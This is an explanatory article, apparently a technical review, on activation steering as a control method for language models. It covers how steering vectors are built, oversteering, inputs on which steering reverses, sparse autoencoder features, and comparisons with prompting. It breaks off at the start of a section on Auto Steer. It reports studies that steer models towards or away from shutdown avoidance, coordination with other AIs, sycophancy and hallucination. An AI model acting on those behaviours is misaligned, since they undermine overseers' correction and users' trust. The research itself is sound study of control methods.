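# Activation Steering as a Control Method: Reliability, Oversteering and Causal Limits

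## How a steering vector is made and applied

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to the model's internal state while it runs. The prompt and the weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, stay the same. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version that needs only one pair of contrasting prompts, and Nina Rimsky and colleagues extended it in 2024 to averages over hundreds of pairs. Researchers have since used it to raise or lower refusals, flattery, invented facts, emotional tone and personality traits. The method is attractive for AI safety because, if a behaviour has a direction inside the model, an operator could turn it up or down without retraining. Whether an operator should trust such a control depends on how the method works.

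### The residual stream

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes that list through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which does further calculation on each token separately. Each step adds its result to the numbers already in the list. This running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation. After the last layer, the model turns the final list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

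Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model that appears in much of the steering literature, has 32 layers, and each of its activations holds 4,096 numbers. An activation can be pictured as an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions, with a direction and a length. A single addition at one layer is enough to alter a whole answer, because every later layer reads the same running sum. A change at layer 13, for example, affects all the layers above it and, through attention, the tokens that the model has yet to write.

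### From pairs of prompts to a vector

A steering vector is usually made by contrasting a model's activations on paired examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) illustrates this with short-sighted reward seeking. One question offers the model a choice between ten dollars now and a hundred dollars after a week, labeled A and B. Braun runs the question through the model twice, once with the letter of the impatient answer filled in and once with the letter of the patient answer, and records the layer 13 activation at that letter. The two texts differ only in the final letter, so subtracting one activation from the other cancels most of what they share. The difference from a single pair would still reflect details specific to that question, including the difference between the letters A and B, so Braun averages the differences over 250 pairs.

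Write h⁺ for an activation on an example of the behaviour, h⁻ for one on its opposite, and N for the number of pairs. The steering vector v is

v = (1/N) · Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so the method is called "difference of means". Steering with a difference of means over many matched pairs of answers is called contrastive activation addition (CAA).

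Subtracting one mean from the other removes only what the two sets of text have in common, so the resulting vector captures every average difference between them, including differences unrelated to the target behaviour. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such differences in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. For ten concepts, they built two training sets of equal size, one with a natural mix of topics and one that drew about 90% of its examples from a single cluster of topics. They then computed a variant of the difference of means that subtracts the average over all concepts instead of the average over opposites. With the skewed data, its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale that runs to 2. The vector now pointed mostly towards the topic, with a cosine similarity of 0.849 to the topic direction, where 1 would mean the same direction.

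### The addition

Steering replaces each activation h at the chosen layer:

h → h + αv

The coefficient α sets the strength and sign of the steering. A positive α should increase the behaviour, a negative α should reduce it, and α = 0 leaves the model unchanged.

Most experiments steer in a model's middle layers. *Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) measured activations on harmful and harmless prompts in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B and found that the two groups overlap in the early layers, separate clearly in the middle layers and separate less strongly near the end. The results of *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) roughly agree. Raj searched four models for the layer at which steering moved each of seven behaviours most, and found layers 11 to 16 of 32 in two Llama models and a Mistral model, but layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5. Other groups use one fixed layer per model.

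Steering usually adds the vector at every token of the answer, starting where the prompt ends. Each steered token then becomes part of the text the model continues from.

An invented model with activations of only two numbers shows the whole procedure. Suppose someone wants a vector for cheerfulness and has two pairs of prompts:

| | Cheerful | Gloomy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (6, 3) | (4, 4) | (2, −1) |
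| Pair 2 | (7, 5) | (5, 2) | (2, 3) |
| Average | (6.5, 4) | (4.5, 3) | (2, 1) |

The steering vector is (2, 1). The two pairs' differences have the same first number but different second numbers, so their average matches neither pair. Suppose a new prompt produces the activation (4, 3). At α = 1, steering moves it to (6, 4), close to the average cheerful example. At α = 4, steering moves it to (12, 7), but none of the four examples had a first number above 7 or a second above 5. The later layers learned to process the activations that the model normally produces, so they may not handle (12, 7) sensibly.

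### Relative strength

The coefficient alone does not tell how hard a push is, because that depends on the length of the vector and on the length of the activations it lands on. Raj's measure of relative strength, η, takes both into account:

η = |α| × (length of v) / (typical length of the residual stream at that layer)

The typical length is an average over tokens in the unsteered model. If the steering vector has length 10, the residual stream has typical length 50 and α = 2, then η = 2 × 10 / 50 = 0.4, so the added vector is 40% as long as a typical activation.

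Residual length tends to grow with depth because each layer adds to the running sum. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, found exponential growth in every model they tested, with patterns that differed even within one model family. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports an abrupt increase in a model with two billion parameters, from about 75 at layer 22 to about 188 at layer 24. A vector of length 15 at α = 1 would have a relative strength of 0.2 at layer 22 and 0.08 at layer 24. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports that residual length also increases with model size, but notes that researchers still conventionally report the raw coefficient.

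The coefficient α needed for a given effect also depends on how the vector is made. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, compared difference-of-means vectors with vectors taken from a trained classifier. In two of their three models, the classifier vectors needed coefficients roughly 20 times larger for a comparable effect. In the third, the classifier vectors needed coefficients over 20 times smaller than in the other two models. The same α may therefore represent very different steering strengths in different papers.

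Relative strength fixes most of this, though probably not all. In *Look Before You Steer*, the push already scaled with the residual length, so a given coefficient meant the same η at both layers, yet the output at layer 24 still lost its coherence. The paper attributes this to the push being about 2.5 times longer in absolute terms. η = 1, where the push is as long as the residual stream, is also not a natural setting. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of steering a vision-language model towards fear, reports residual lengths of about 244 to 391 at the layers it steers and difference-of-means vectors of length 33 to 59. Adding the raw vector once therefore gives an η of around one seventh, and η = 1 would require a push about seven times larger than any contrast in the data.

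### Oversteering, drift and collapse

Fan and colleagues also ran one of the larger studies of how a model's answers change as α rises. They steered three small models towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts, producing about 1.4 million answers, and used another language model to classify them. For example, when the prompt is "What is machine learning?" and the concept is using emojis, the model gives an ordinary definition without emojis if α is too small. At a suitable α, the definition contains a few emojis. If α is too large, the model gives a long row of emojis instead of a definition. Across all the answers, the share of successes first rose with α and then fell. The position and width of the useful range of α varied widely between concepts, and somewhat less between prompts.

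Oversteering means using a coefficient so large that damage to the output outweighs any further gain in the target behaviour. The damage takes two forms, semantic drift and collapse. In semantic drift, the output moves away from the meaning of the prompt and towards the content of the steering vector. For example, a model asked about machine learning and steered towards the sea might write well-formed paragraphs about harbours. In collapse, the output stops being usable text, as with the row of emojis, or when the model repeats one phrase endlessly or breaks off early. Drift is easier to miss because it passes a check on fluency alone and counts as a success in a check for the target concept.

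### The linear representation hypothesis

Why would anyone expect addition to change a behaviour in an orderly way? The usual answer is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a post by researchers who had tested several steering methods, observes that much of the field assumes it implicitly. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the researcher Chris Olah separates two properties that make a representation linear in the mathematical sense:

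- Intensity as scaling: more of a concept means a longer arrow in the same direction.
- Composition as addition: when two concepts are present together, the activation contains the sum of their arrows.

Together they let one write an activation as

h = x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + x₃f₃ + …

where each f is the direction of a concept and each x is its intensity. Steering then looks almost like a theorem. If the positive and negative examples differ only in the intensity of the first concept, subtracting their averages cancels every other term and leaves a multiple of f₁. Adding αf₁ to a new activation gives (x₁ + α)f₁ + x₂f₂ + x₃f₃ + …, which is the activation the model would have had with more of the first concept and everything else unchanged.

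However, the hypothesis alone is not enough to support the argument. Real examples seldom differ in only one concept, as the skewed topics showed. Directions may also overlap. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) points out that an activation of d numbers has room for at most d directions at right angles to one another. In a model with more concepts than that, pushing the activation along one direction therefore also moves it along others. Braun raises the possibility that scaling holds only over a limited range and then saturates. The hypothesis also concerns activations that arise in ordinary use, and does not predict how later layers respond to an intensity several times greater than any that occurred in training.

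*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists many concepts that behave like directions, which supports the weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts are directions. Counterexamples such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, are evidence against the strong version, that all concepts are directions. The best-known mathematical results in favour of the hypothesis apply only to a model's final layer, according to the survey, whereas steering mostly happens in the middle layers.

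### Cost and reversibility

The two established ways to change a model's behaviour are prompting and fine-tuning. A prompt needs no access to the model's internals, but it takes up space in the context on every call and stops applying once someone deletes it. Fine-tuning changes the weights or trains a small set of extra ones, which requires more data and a training run. To undo it, the operator goes back to the old weights.

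Steering requires access to activations, so only a model's developer and people who hold a copy of the weights can use it. It takes little computation. Making a vector from Braun's 250 pairs requires 500 passes through the model and no training. The vector is a list of 4,096 numbers, and adding it once per token is negligible next to the billions of operations the model already performs. Setting α to zero immediately restores the original model, although any text written under steering stays in the context. Steering can also be combined with a prompt.

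Most of the work is in finding a good layer and coefficient. For each behaviour, Raj first scanned all of a model's layers at α = −1 and α = +1, then tried nine coefficients at each of nine neighbouring layers. Raj measured how steering affected the model's other abilities only after that search.

### Four tests of a trustworthy control

Suppose a company is considering a steering vector to keep a deployed assistant from flattering its users. The vector is inexpensive and can be switched off, but these advantages don't make it a reliable control. Four tests help determine whether the company should rely on it.

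A reliable steering vector works on nearly every input. A vector can have a good average effect yet do nothing on some prompts and have the opposite effect on others, and Braun notes that both occur. Steerability, which is how much and in which direction a behaviour changes as the coefficient changes, therefore has to be measured for each input.

Increasing the coefficient α should strengthen the behaviour by an amount the operator can estimate beforehand, up to a limit the operator also knows. This is hard to achieve. For some of the concepts that Fan and colleagues tried, a small increase in α took steering from too weak to too strong.

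A steering vector should change only the behaviour it targets, leaving the model's knowledge, fluency and other safety behaviours intact. Braun cites a case in which steering towards positive sentiment also made a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, a side effect one would not think to look for. Evidence that a vector meets this standard is always provisional, because it covers only the abilities that somebody measured.

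A steering vector may work for a reason other than the one its label suggests. A vector labeled "honesty" might reduce false statements by making the model say less, or just by disturbing it. To check for disturbance, researchers compare it with control vectors, which are random or unrelated vectors of the same strength. Raj adds a better comparison, a vector made from the same examples with the positive and negative labels swapped at random. If the real vector reduces false statements more than these do, its direction matters. This doesn't show that the model uses the same direction when it is honest without steering, and Raj doesn't infer that it does. The reason a vector works matters even to an operator who cares only about results, because it determines where the vector will stop working. If the "honesty" vector works by shortening answers, it may fail on questions that need long ones.

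## The first demonstrations on GPT-2 and Llama 2, and their re-testing

The early evidence for steering consisted of sample texts and average scores. When other researchers measured the effect of the same kind of vector on each question separately, they found that it often shifted answers in the opposite direction from the one intended.

### One pair of prompts

The sample texts in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* come from GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters that continues text instead of answering questions. For one sample, the researchers ran the words "Anger" and "Calm" through the model and subtracted the layer 20 activations for "Calm" from those for "Anger". They then added ten times the difference to the activations at the start of the prompt "I think you're". The unsteered model continued with "a little bit out of touch" and a complaint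 about advertising budgets, while the steered model produced insults and a story about getting banned from Reddit.

To test whether the vector just works like an extra word in the prompt, the researchers took the embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm", which are the numbers the model looks up for each word before any layer has run, and added their difference at layer 20. The text came out little angrier, if at all. They concluded that the model turns the word into a direction for anger mostly in the first twenty layers. But the paper notes that activations in the earliest layers are much smaller in magnitude, so the embedding difference may have had little effect simply because it was smaller.

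The samples show that a single pair of prompts can work, but not how often. The researchers tried different pairs until they found good ones, generated three texts for each and printed the most compelling. They left out one of twelve vectors because its first three texts were unimpressive. They also printed some failures. When they added "Love" at α = +3 without subtracting anything, a text beginning "I hate you because" stayed thoroughly hateful, although "Love" minus "Hate" had turned the same opening into a declaration of love. A wedding vector at α = +100 produced broken sentences about weddings.

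Adding a wedding vector at the best layer raised the share of GPT-2 XL's texts containing a wedding-related word from about 2% to more than 90%. Steering Meta's Llama 3 8B to continue negative film reviews in a positive tone raised the success rate from 42% to 67%. It also made the text less fluent and cut its similarity to the original review from 0.43 to 0.28, an early sign of semantic drift. The wedding vector did almost no damage to GPT-2 XL's factual recall, but the test included no other vectors.

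### Hundreds of pairs on Llama 2

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery (who earlier published as Rimsky), Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) applied CAA to the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. They chose seven behaviours to steer: coordinating with other AIs, corrigibility (accepting changes to one's own goals), hallucination (inventing facts), preferring small immediate rewards, expressing a desire to avoid shutdown, sycophancy (flattering the user) and refusing requests.

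The vectors came from multiple-choice questions, and the researchers tested them on 50 unseen questions of the same kind for each behaviour. They also asked the models open-ended questions and had GPT-4 rate how strongly each answer showed the behaviour. The table gives the average probability of the answer matching the behaviour in the 13B model and the average rating in the 7B model, with steering at layer 13 in both. The paper describes the rating scale as 1 to 10, but several averages are below 1.

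| Behaviour | Multiple choice, 13B: α = −1 | α = 0 | α = +1 | Open-ended, 7B: α = −1 | α = 0 | α = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 |
| Short-sighted reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
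| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |

On multiple choice, six of the seven behaviours moved as intended in both directions. The exception was sycophancy, which fell slightly when the researchers added its vector. The open-ended ratings were more mixed. Refusal hardly moved, and coordination with other AIs rose whether the researchers added or subtracted the vector. The paper's conclusion that steering worked for all seven behaviours is somewhat stronger than these figures at α = ±1 support. Still, the method did succeed in changing free text in the right direction for five behaviours, using vectors built only from answer letters.

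The researchers also compared the vectors with system prompts, standing instructions placed before the conversation. For four of the seven behaviours, adding the vector alone to the 13B model produced more of the behaviour than a prompt alone. The two often worked together. For corrigibility, a prompt raised the score from 0.57 to 0.79, and adding the vector to the prompt raised it to 0.93. The researchers acknowledge that a longer search might have found better prompts.

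Text quality fell at larger coefficients, according to both GPT-4 and human readers, so Panickssery and colleagues restricted the range. They suggest that adding the vector at every token limits how large the coefficient can be. To measure general knowledge, they gave the 13B model ten questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a standard test, with two options per question. The average probability of the right answer was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with the various vectors at α = ±1. Guessing between two options would score about 0.5, so the worst case, subtracting the hallucination vector, removed nearly half of the model's margin over guessing, though the researchers treat the overall result as no significant effect.

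### Steerability question by question

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested CAA on 40 datasets, each covering one behaviour or trait, including political and religious views and several of the behaviours in the original study. They checked every layer for the strongest effect, then steered Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 13 and Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 14B Chat at layer 21.

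Before a language model computes probabilities, it gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. For each question, Tan and colleagues took the logit of the answer that matches the behaviour and subtracted the logit of the other answer:

m = logit(matching answer) − logit(other answer)

Tan and colleagues computed m, the matching answer's lead, at seven coefficients from α = −1.5 to α = +1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope is the steerability. A slope of 2 means that raising α by one adds 2 to m, and a slope near zero means the vector has little effect. If the slope is negative, the vector reduces the behaviour it should increase, and they call the question anti-steerable.

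Steerability varied widely within every dataset. Every dataset contained anti-steerable questions, and in several they made up almost half of the questions. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, later found similar results on 36 of these datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat. They compared m at α = 1 with m at α = 0 on 500 test questions per dataset. Steering lowered m on about a third of all questions, and on 3% to 50% of the questions in individual datasets.

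A vector unrelated to the behaviour would probably raise m on about half of the questions and lower it on the rest, so a share of 50% is about what we would expect with no control over direction. Counting signs exaggerates the problem in one respect, because a tiny reversal counts as much as a large one, and a lower m doesn't necessarily change the model's answer. But not all the reversals were small. In some datasets, including the one on short-sighted reward, the slopes formed two separate clusters, and in some of these datasets one whole cluster was negative.

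### What the average hides

The averages in the first CAA results were probably correct, but they could look orderly even with a third of questions going the wrong way. A vector that works moderately on every question can have the same average effect as one that works strongly on some questions and has the opposite effect on others. For example, if six questions out of ten have a slope of +3 and four have a slope of −2, the average is (18 − 8) / 10 = +1, the same as if all ten had a slope of +1. Fitting one line to the averaged scores also hides the difference, because its slope always equals the average of the ten separate slopes.

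The same applies to probabilities. In the 13B model, adding the short-sighted reward vector raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.49 to 0.66. Every question may have gained 0.17, or two thirds may have gained 0.30 while the rest lost 0.09. The difference matters to an operator. If the probability falls on a particular kind of question, some users will get the opposite of the intended behaviour nearly every time, even though the overall score looks good.

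### Answer letters and other accidents

Tan and colleagues found that in many datasets the answer's label distinguished the two kinds of questions. In the multiple-choice format, the matching answer can be option A or option B, and in many datasets it can also be "Yes" or "No". Although the researchers had balanced these labels in the examples they used to make the vectors, many vectors worked much better when the matching answer had one label than when it had the other. On a dataset about accepting a change to a neutral goal, steering worked better towards B, while on one about self-awareness it worked better towards A. Neither A nor B was generally easier to steer towards, but "Yes" tended to be easier than "No".

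This differs from the familiar tendency of language models to favour the first option, because here the label changes the slope. A model that always favours A has a higher m whenever A is the matching answer, but if the preference is the same at every α, the slope doesn't change. Correcting the model's usual preference for a letter therefore won't fix the problem, and balancing the training examples had already failed to fix it. These labels explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others. Tan and colleagues suspect that further biases of this kind exist.

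The bias also affects how to interpret the successes. If a corrigibility vector works mainly when the right answer is B, then it partly controls the choice of letter, which is a feature of the test. Free text has no option B, and nobody knows which accidental features of a conversation would bias steering in the same way.

The method itself is another source of variation. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that CAA doesn't account for how much of the behaviour the model already shows in a given context, so α alone doesn't determine how much it will show after steering. If one prompt already makes the model likely to refuse and another doesn't, the same steering will produce different levels of refusal. This can explain why the effect of steering differs between prompts, but it doesn't by itself explain why the sign should flip.

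### Changing the prompt

An operator would make a vector once and use it under unforeseen system prompts and user messages. Tan and colleagues simulated this by adding an instruction for or against the behaviour. In a dataset about whether the model believes it is being watched, for example, the instruction was "You believe you are being watched by humans" or its opposite. In some tests they made the vector under a neutral prompt and applied it when the user's message contained such an instruction. In others they made it under a system prompt that encouraged the behaviour and applied it when the user's message discouraged it, or the reverse.

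Behaviours that were easy to steer under the original prompt mostly stayed easy to steer after the prompt changed. The rank correlation between steerability before and after the change was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. Average steerability fell, more so for Qwen, and for some behaviours the vector lost much of its effect.

Vectors transferred somewhat better between two prompts when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both. The correlation between the difference in behaviour and the success of the transfer was weak, at −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. The result is still awkward for operators, who usually want steering for situations in which the model would otherwise do something else.

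### Do the results hold across models?

The ranking of behaviours by how easily they can be steered seems to be largely the same across models. Between Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, the rank correlation was 0.77 under the original prompts. Tan and colleagues also found high correlations when they added Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and they conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. If so, testing one model may give a fair idea of which behaviours will be difficult to steer in another.

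*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) covered a much broader range of models and found less encouraging results, though for different methods. It tested three techniques, not including CAA, on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The technique closest to CAA, the function vector, condenses worked examples of a task into a single vector. Adding that vector should let the model do the task with no examples in its prompt. A task vector serves the same purpose but replaces the activation instead of adding to it. The tasks were simple, such as giving the opposite of a word, naming a country's capital or translating a word.

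Da Silva and colleagues compared each steered model with the same model given five examples in its prompt. With settings close to the original ones, function vectors reached 90% of the five-example performance in only 20% of the combinations of model and task. A search over layers, strengths and the number of model components used to build the vector raised this to 52%. Task vectors reached the same threshold in 35% of combinations. Even after the search, about a quarter of the combinations failed to reach half of the five-example performance. These are best-case figures, because they use the best setting found for each combination.

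Their third technique, DoLa, compares the model's final predictions with those from an earlier layer to make answers more factual, without adding a vector. It improved the first generation of Llama, on which its inventors had tested it, but did little for most of the other models and made some worse. The researchers found no clear pattern linking these differences to the number of layers, attention type, vocabulary size or other design features.

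These results are compatible with those of Tan and colleagues, because two models can agree on which behaviours are easiest to steer and still differ greatly in how far steering moves them. Da Silva and colleagues also tested word tasks rather than the opinions and dispositions that Tan and colleagues studied. Still, the survey is a good reason not to assume that a steering result from one or two models will carry over to another.

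### Agreement among the training pairs

If steerability depends mostly on the dataset, then something in the dataset's activations should reveal it. Braun and colleagues looked at the individual differences that go into the average. The invented cheerfulness vector shows why these matter. Its two pairs roughly agreed, but two pairs that disagree could have given exactly the same average:

| | Differences | Average | Cosine similarity to the average |
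|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that agree | (2, −1) and (2, 3) | (2, 1) | 0.60 and 0.87 |
| Pairs that disagree | (5, 1) and (−1, 1) | (2, 1) | 0.96 and −0.32 |

The steering vector is the same in both cases, but in the second case one pair points partly against it. If many prompts are like that pair, steering along (2, 1) will move those prompts away from cheerfulness.

Braun and colleagues computed these similarities for 250 pairs in each of the 36 datasets. The differences mostly pointed the same way as the steering vector in the six most steerable datasets, but were scattered in the six least steerable, where some were at right angles to it. Datasets with higher agreement tended to have a larger average effect and fewer anti-steerable questions. This supports the explanation that steering fails for some behaviours because no single direction fits most examples, so the average fits few of them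 well.

A second measure gave a similar result. Draw a line through the average positive activation and the average negative activation, and mark where each individual activation falls along it. The discriminability index d′ measures how well the two groups separate:

d′ = (distance between the two averages) / (typical spread within a group)

The groups formed tight clusters with a clear gap in the easily steered datasets and overlapped in the others. In the thesis that extends this work, Braun also examines the lengths of the differences, but names only their agreement in direction and the separation between the groups as predictors of success.

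More data would probably not have improved the weak vectors. In most datasets, a vector made from 150 pairs already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to one made from 500, so adding pairs beyond 250 would have changed it little. Different training prompts didn't help much either. Braun and colleagues tried seven kinds, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. The resulting vectors often pointed in quite different directions, but no kind clearly did better than the rest. These results all come from one model and from multiple-choice questions.

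### Predicting steerability in advance

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the search for predictors to six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and to 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. They calculated each predictor from the activations used to make the vector, then measured steerability on separate questions. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

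signal-to-noise ratio = (length of v)² / (variance of positive activations + variance of negative activations)

Each variance is a sum over all the numbers in the activation. The ratio is high when the two averages are far apart compared with the scatter around them. Across all models, datasets and layers, its correlation with steerability was 0.76, so it accounts for a little under 60% of the variation in steerability. Braun's measure of agreement predicted steerability nearly as well.

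The correlation was still 0.74 when the researchers separately removed differences between datasets and differences between layers. The ratio can therefore help an operator choose a layer for a given behaviour and decide whether the behaviour is worth steering at all. Calculating it requires only the activations already recorded to make the vector, so the operator could discard a poor candidate before generating any steered text.

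To find out why the ratio works, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of the target concept. They mixed in other concepts as noise and computed a difference of means. The ratio closely tracked how well the computed vector matched the true direction, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The ratio was barely related to how many other concepts were active and unrelated to how much their directions overlapped. This suggests that steering often fails because the computed vector doesn't match the concept's true direction. However, the artificial data always contained one true direction, so the experiment couldn't test Braun's suggestion that some behaviours have none.

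These predictions also concern averages. Bhattarai and Alhanai measured steerability as the slope of the mean score over a whole test set, which can hide reversals on individual inputs. Braun's agreement measure predicts the share of anti-steerable questions in a dataset, but not which questions they are. An operator can therefore estimate beforehand whether a vector is likely to be poor, but must still test individual inputs to find those on which a good vector backfires.

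## Steering with learned features compared with prompting

To compute a difference of means, researchers first choose a behaviour and write examples of it. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of directions from a model's activations, and researchers then try to work out what each one represents. They hoped that each direction would capture a single concept, without the unrelated differences that a difference of means picks up. In most comparisons since, however, an ordinary prompt has balanced control and text quality better than steering with these directions.

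### How a sparse autoencoder finds a feature

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds a language model's activations from a few active parts. It first turns an activation h into a long list of values, one for each of thousands or millions of features:

fᵢ(h) = σ(wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

The autoencoder learns the numbers wᵢ and bᵢ, and σ sets low values to zero. It then rebuilds the activation by multiplying each value by a fixed direction dᵢ and adding up the results:

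h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for active features, so most feature values are zero for any given token. The reconstructed activation is a sum of the same form as in the linear representation hypothesis, but with directions learned in training.

Training doesn't label the features, so researchers or another language model label each one by reading the passages on which its value is highest and describing what those passages have in common. The label therefore describes the text that activates the feature, and may not describe what the model does when someone turns the feature up.

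One way to steer with a feature is to add a multiple of its direction, h → h + αdᵢ, as with any other steering vector. Another is clamping, which fixes the feature's value at a chosen number k:

h → h + (k − fᵢ(h)) dᵢ

Clamping a feature to k = 10 adds ten times its direction at a token where the feature is inactive, but adds the direction only once where the feature's value is already 9. Simple addition with α = 10 would raise the value at that second token to 19. Clamping to k = 0 switches the feature off.

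### Golden Gate Claude and the study of social bias

The best-known use of the method is Golden Gate Claude. In May 2024, Anthropic's researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they clamped it to a high value, the model brought up the bridge in answers on other subjects and sometimes described itself as the bridge. The public could talk to this version for about a day. Clamping the feature showed that it affected the output, but the mentions of the bridge in unrelated answers were also semantic drift.

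Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested the same model more systematically. The researchers picked 29 features related to social bias or political ideology and added each feature's direction at nine strengths from −20 to 20. They measured knowledge with MMLU and a set of medical questions, and stereotyping with BBQ, a benchmark covering nine kinds of social bias.

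At steering strengths between −5 and 5, knowledge scores stayed fairly close to normal for all 29 features. Beyond that range, scores dropped sharply and the model sometimes became unusable. The researchers were surprised that every feature had the same usable range. If other features shared this range, an operator could set one limit in advance, but 29 features out of millions is a small sample.

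Within the usable range, some features did what their labels suggested. Turning up a feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, while a feature for left-wing ideology lowered it by 47%. Some also had unexpected effects. Increasing the strength of a feature active on discussions of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, whereas the immigration feature changed them by only 3.9%.

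Anthropic attributes this partly to the researchers' choosing features by the text that activates them. Turning up a feature that is active when people discuss discrimination does not necessarily make a model discriminate less. The study's best result came from two features, one for neutrality and one for considering several perspectives, that reduced bias scores in all nine categories. The second did so without lowering accuracy on the bias questions. In a small comparison on the immigration and abortion questions, prompts achieved their intended effect about as well as features did, with similar side effects.

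### AxBench

A fair comparison between steering and prompting requires a suitable steering strength for each concept, but choosing the best strength on the same questions used for the final evaluation would inflate steering's score.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) addressed both problems in *AXBENCH*. They took 500 concepts from the labels of existing sparse autoencoder features for two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each concept, they steered answers to ten ordinary instructions at 14 strengths, chose the best strength on five of the instructions and scored it on the other five. For the prompting baseline, another language model wrote a prompt for each concept, which they used without tuning, so the comparison if anything favoured steering.

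A language model judged each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and was fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

If any of the three ratings is zero, the overall score is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. An answer that is full of the concept but ignores the instruction, for example one that discusses the Golden Gate Bridge in reply to a tax question, scores zero however fluent it is.

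| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |

Prompting outperformed the steering methods at every layer, and its lead grew with model size. Sparse autoencoder features did worse than the difference of means they were supposed to improve on. The best steering method was ReFT-r1, introduced in the same paper, which trains a single vector both to detect the concept and to make example answers more likely. It came close to prompting at one layer of the smaller model but was far behind on the larger model.

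The sparse autoencoder result partly reflects the quality of the feature labels. Wu and colleagues point out that the automatic labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts, so a feature may have failed because its label was wrong. They tried to correct for this by choosing, for each concept, the feature that best detected it in labeled examples. This raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise the concept, also detected concepts well but steered poorly, scoring 0.940 on detection and 0.098 on steering. Better labels might still help, but steering with a direction that reliably detects a concept evidently does not always produce that concept.

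Researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread in 2026 ran into a similar problem. They collected ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions, but in each group only one feature steered the answer to a given prompt. For example, three features looked as if they could be about blue, but only one steered the answer when the prompt asked what colour a sapphire is. An operator who searches a dictionary of features by label therefore has to test the candidates on prompts.

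### Auto Steer on exam questions

Goodfire, an interpretability company, offered a tool called Auto Steer that chooses features automatically. The user types a request such as "be funny". The tool generates examples with and without that behaviour, looks for sparse autoencoder features that distinguish the two sets, and optimises a value for each feature. It returns a short list of features and values to apply while the model runs.

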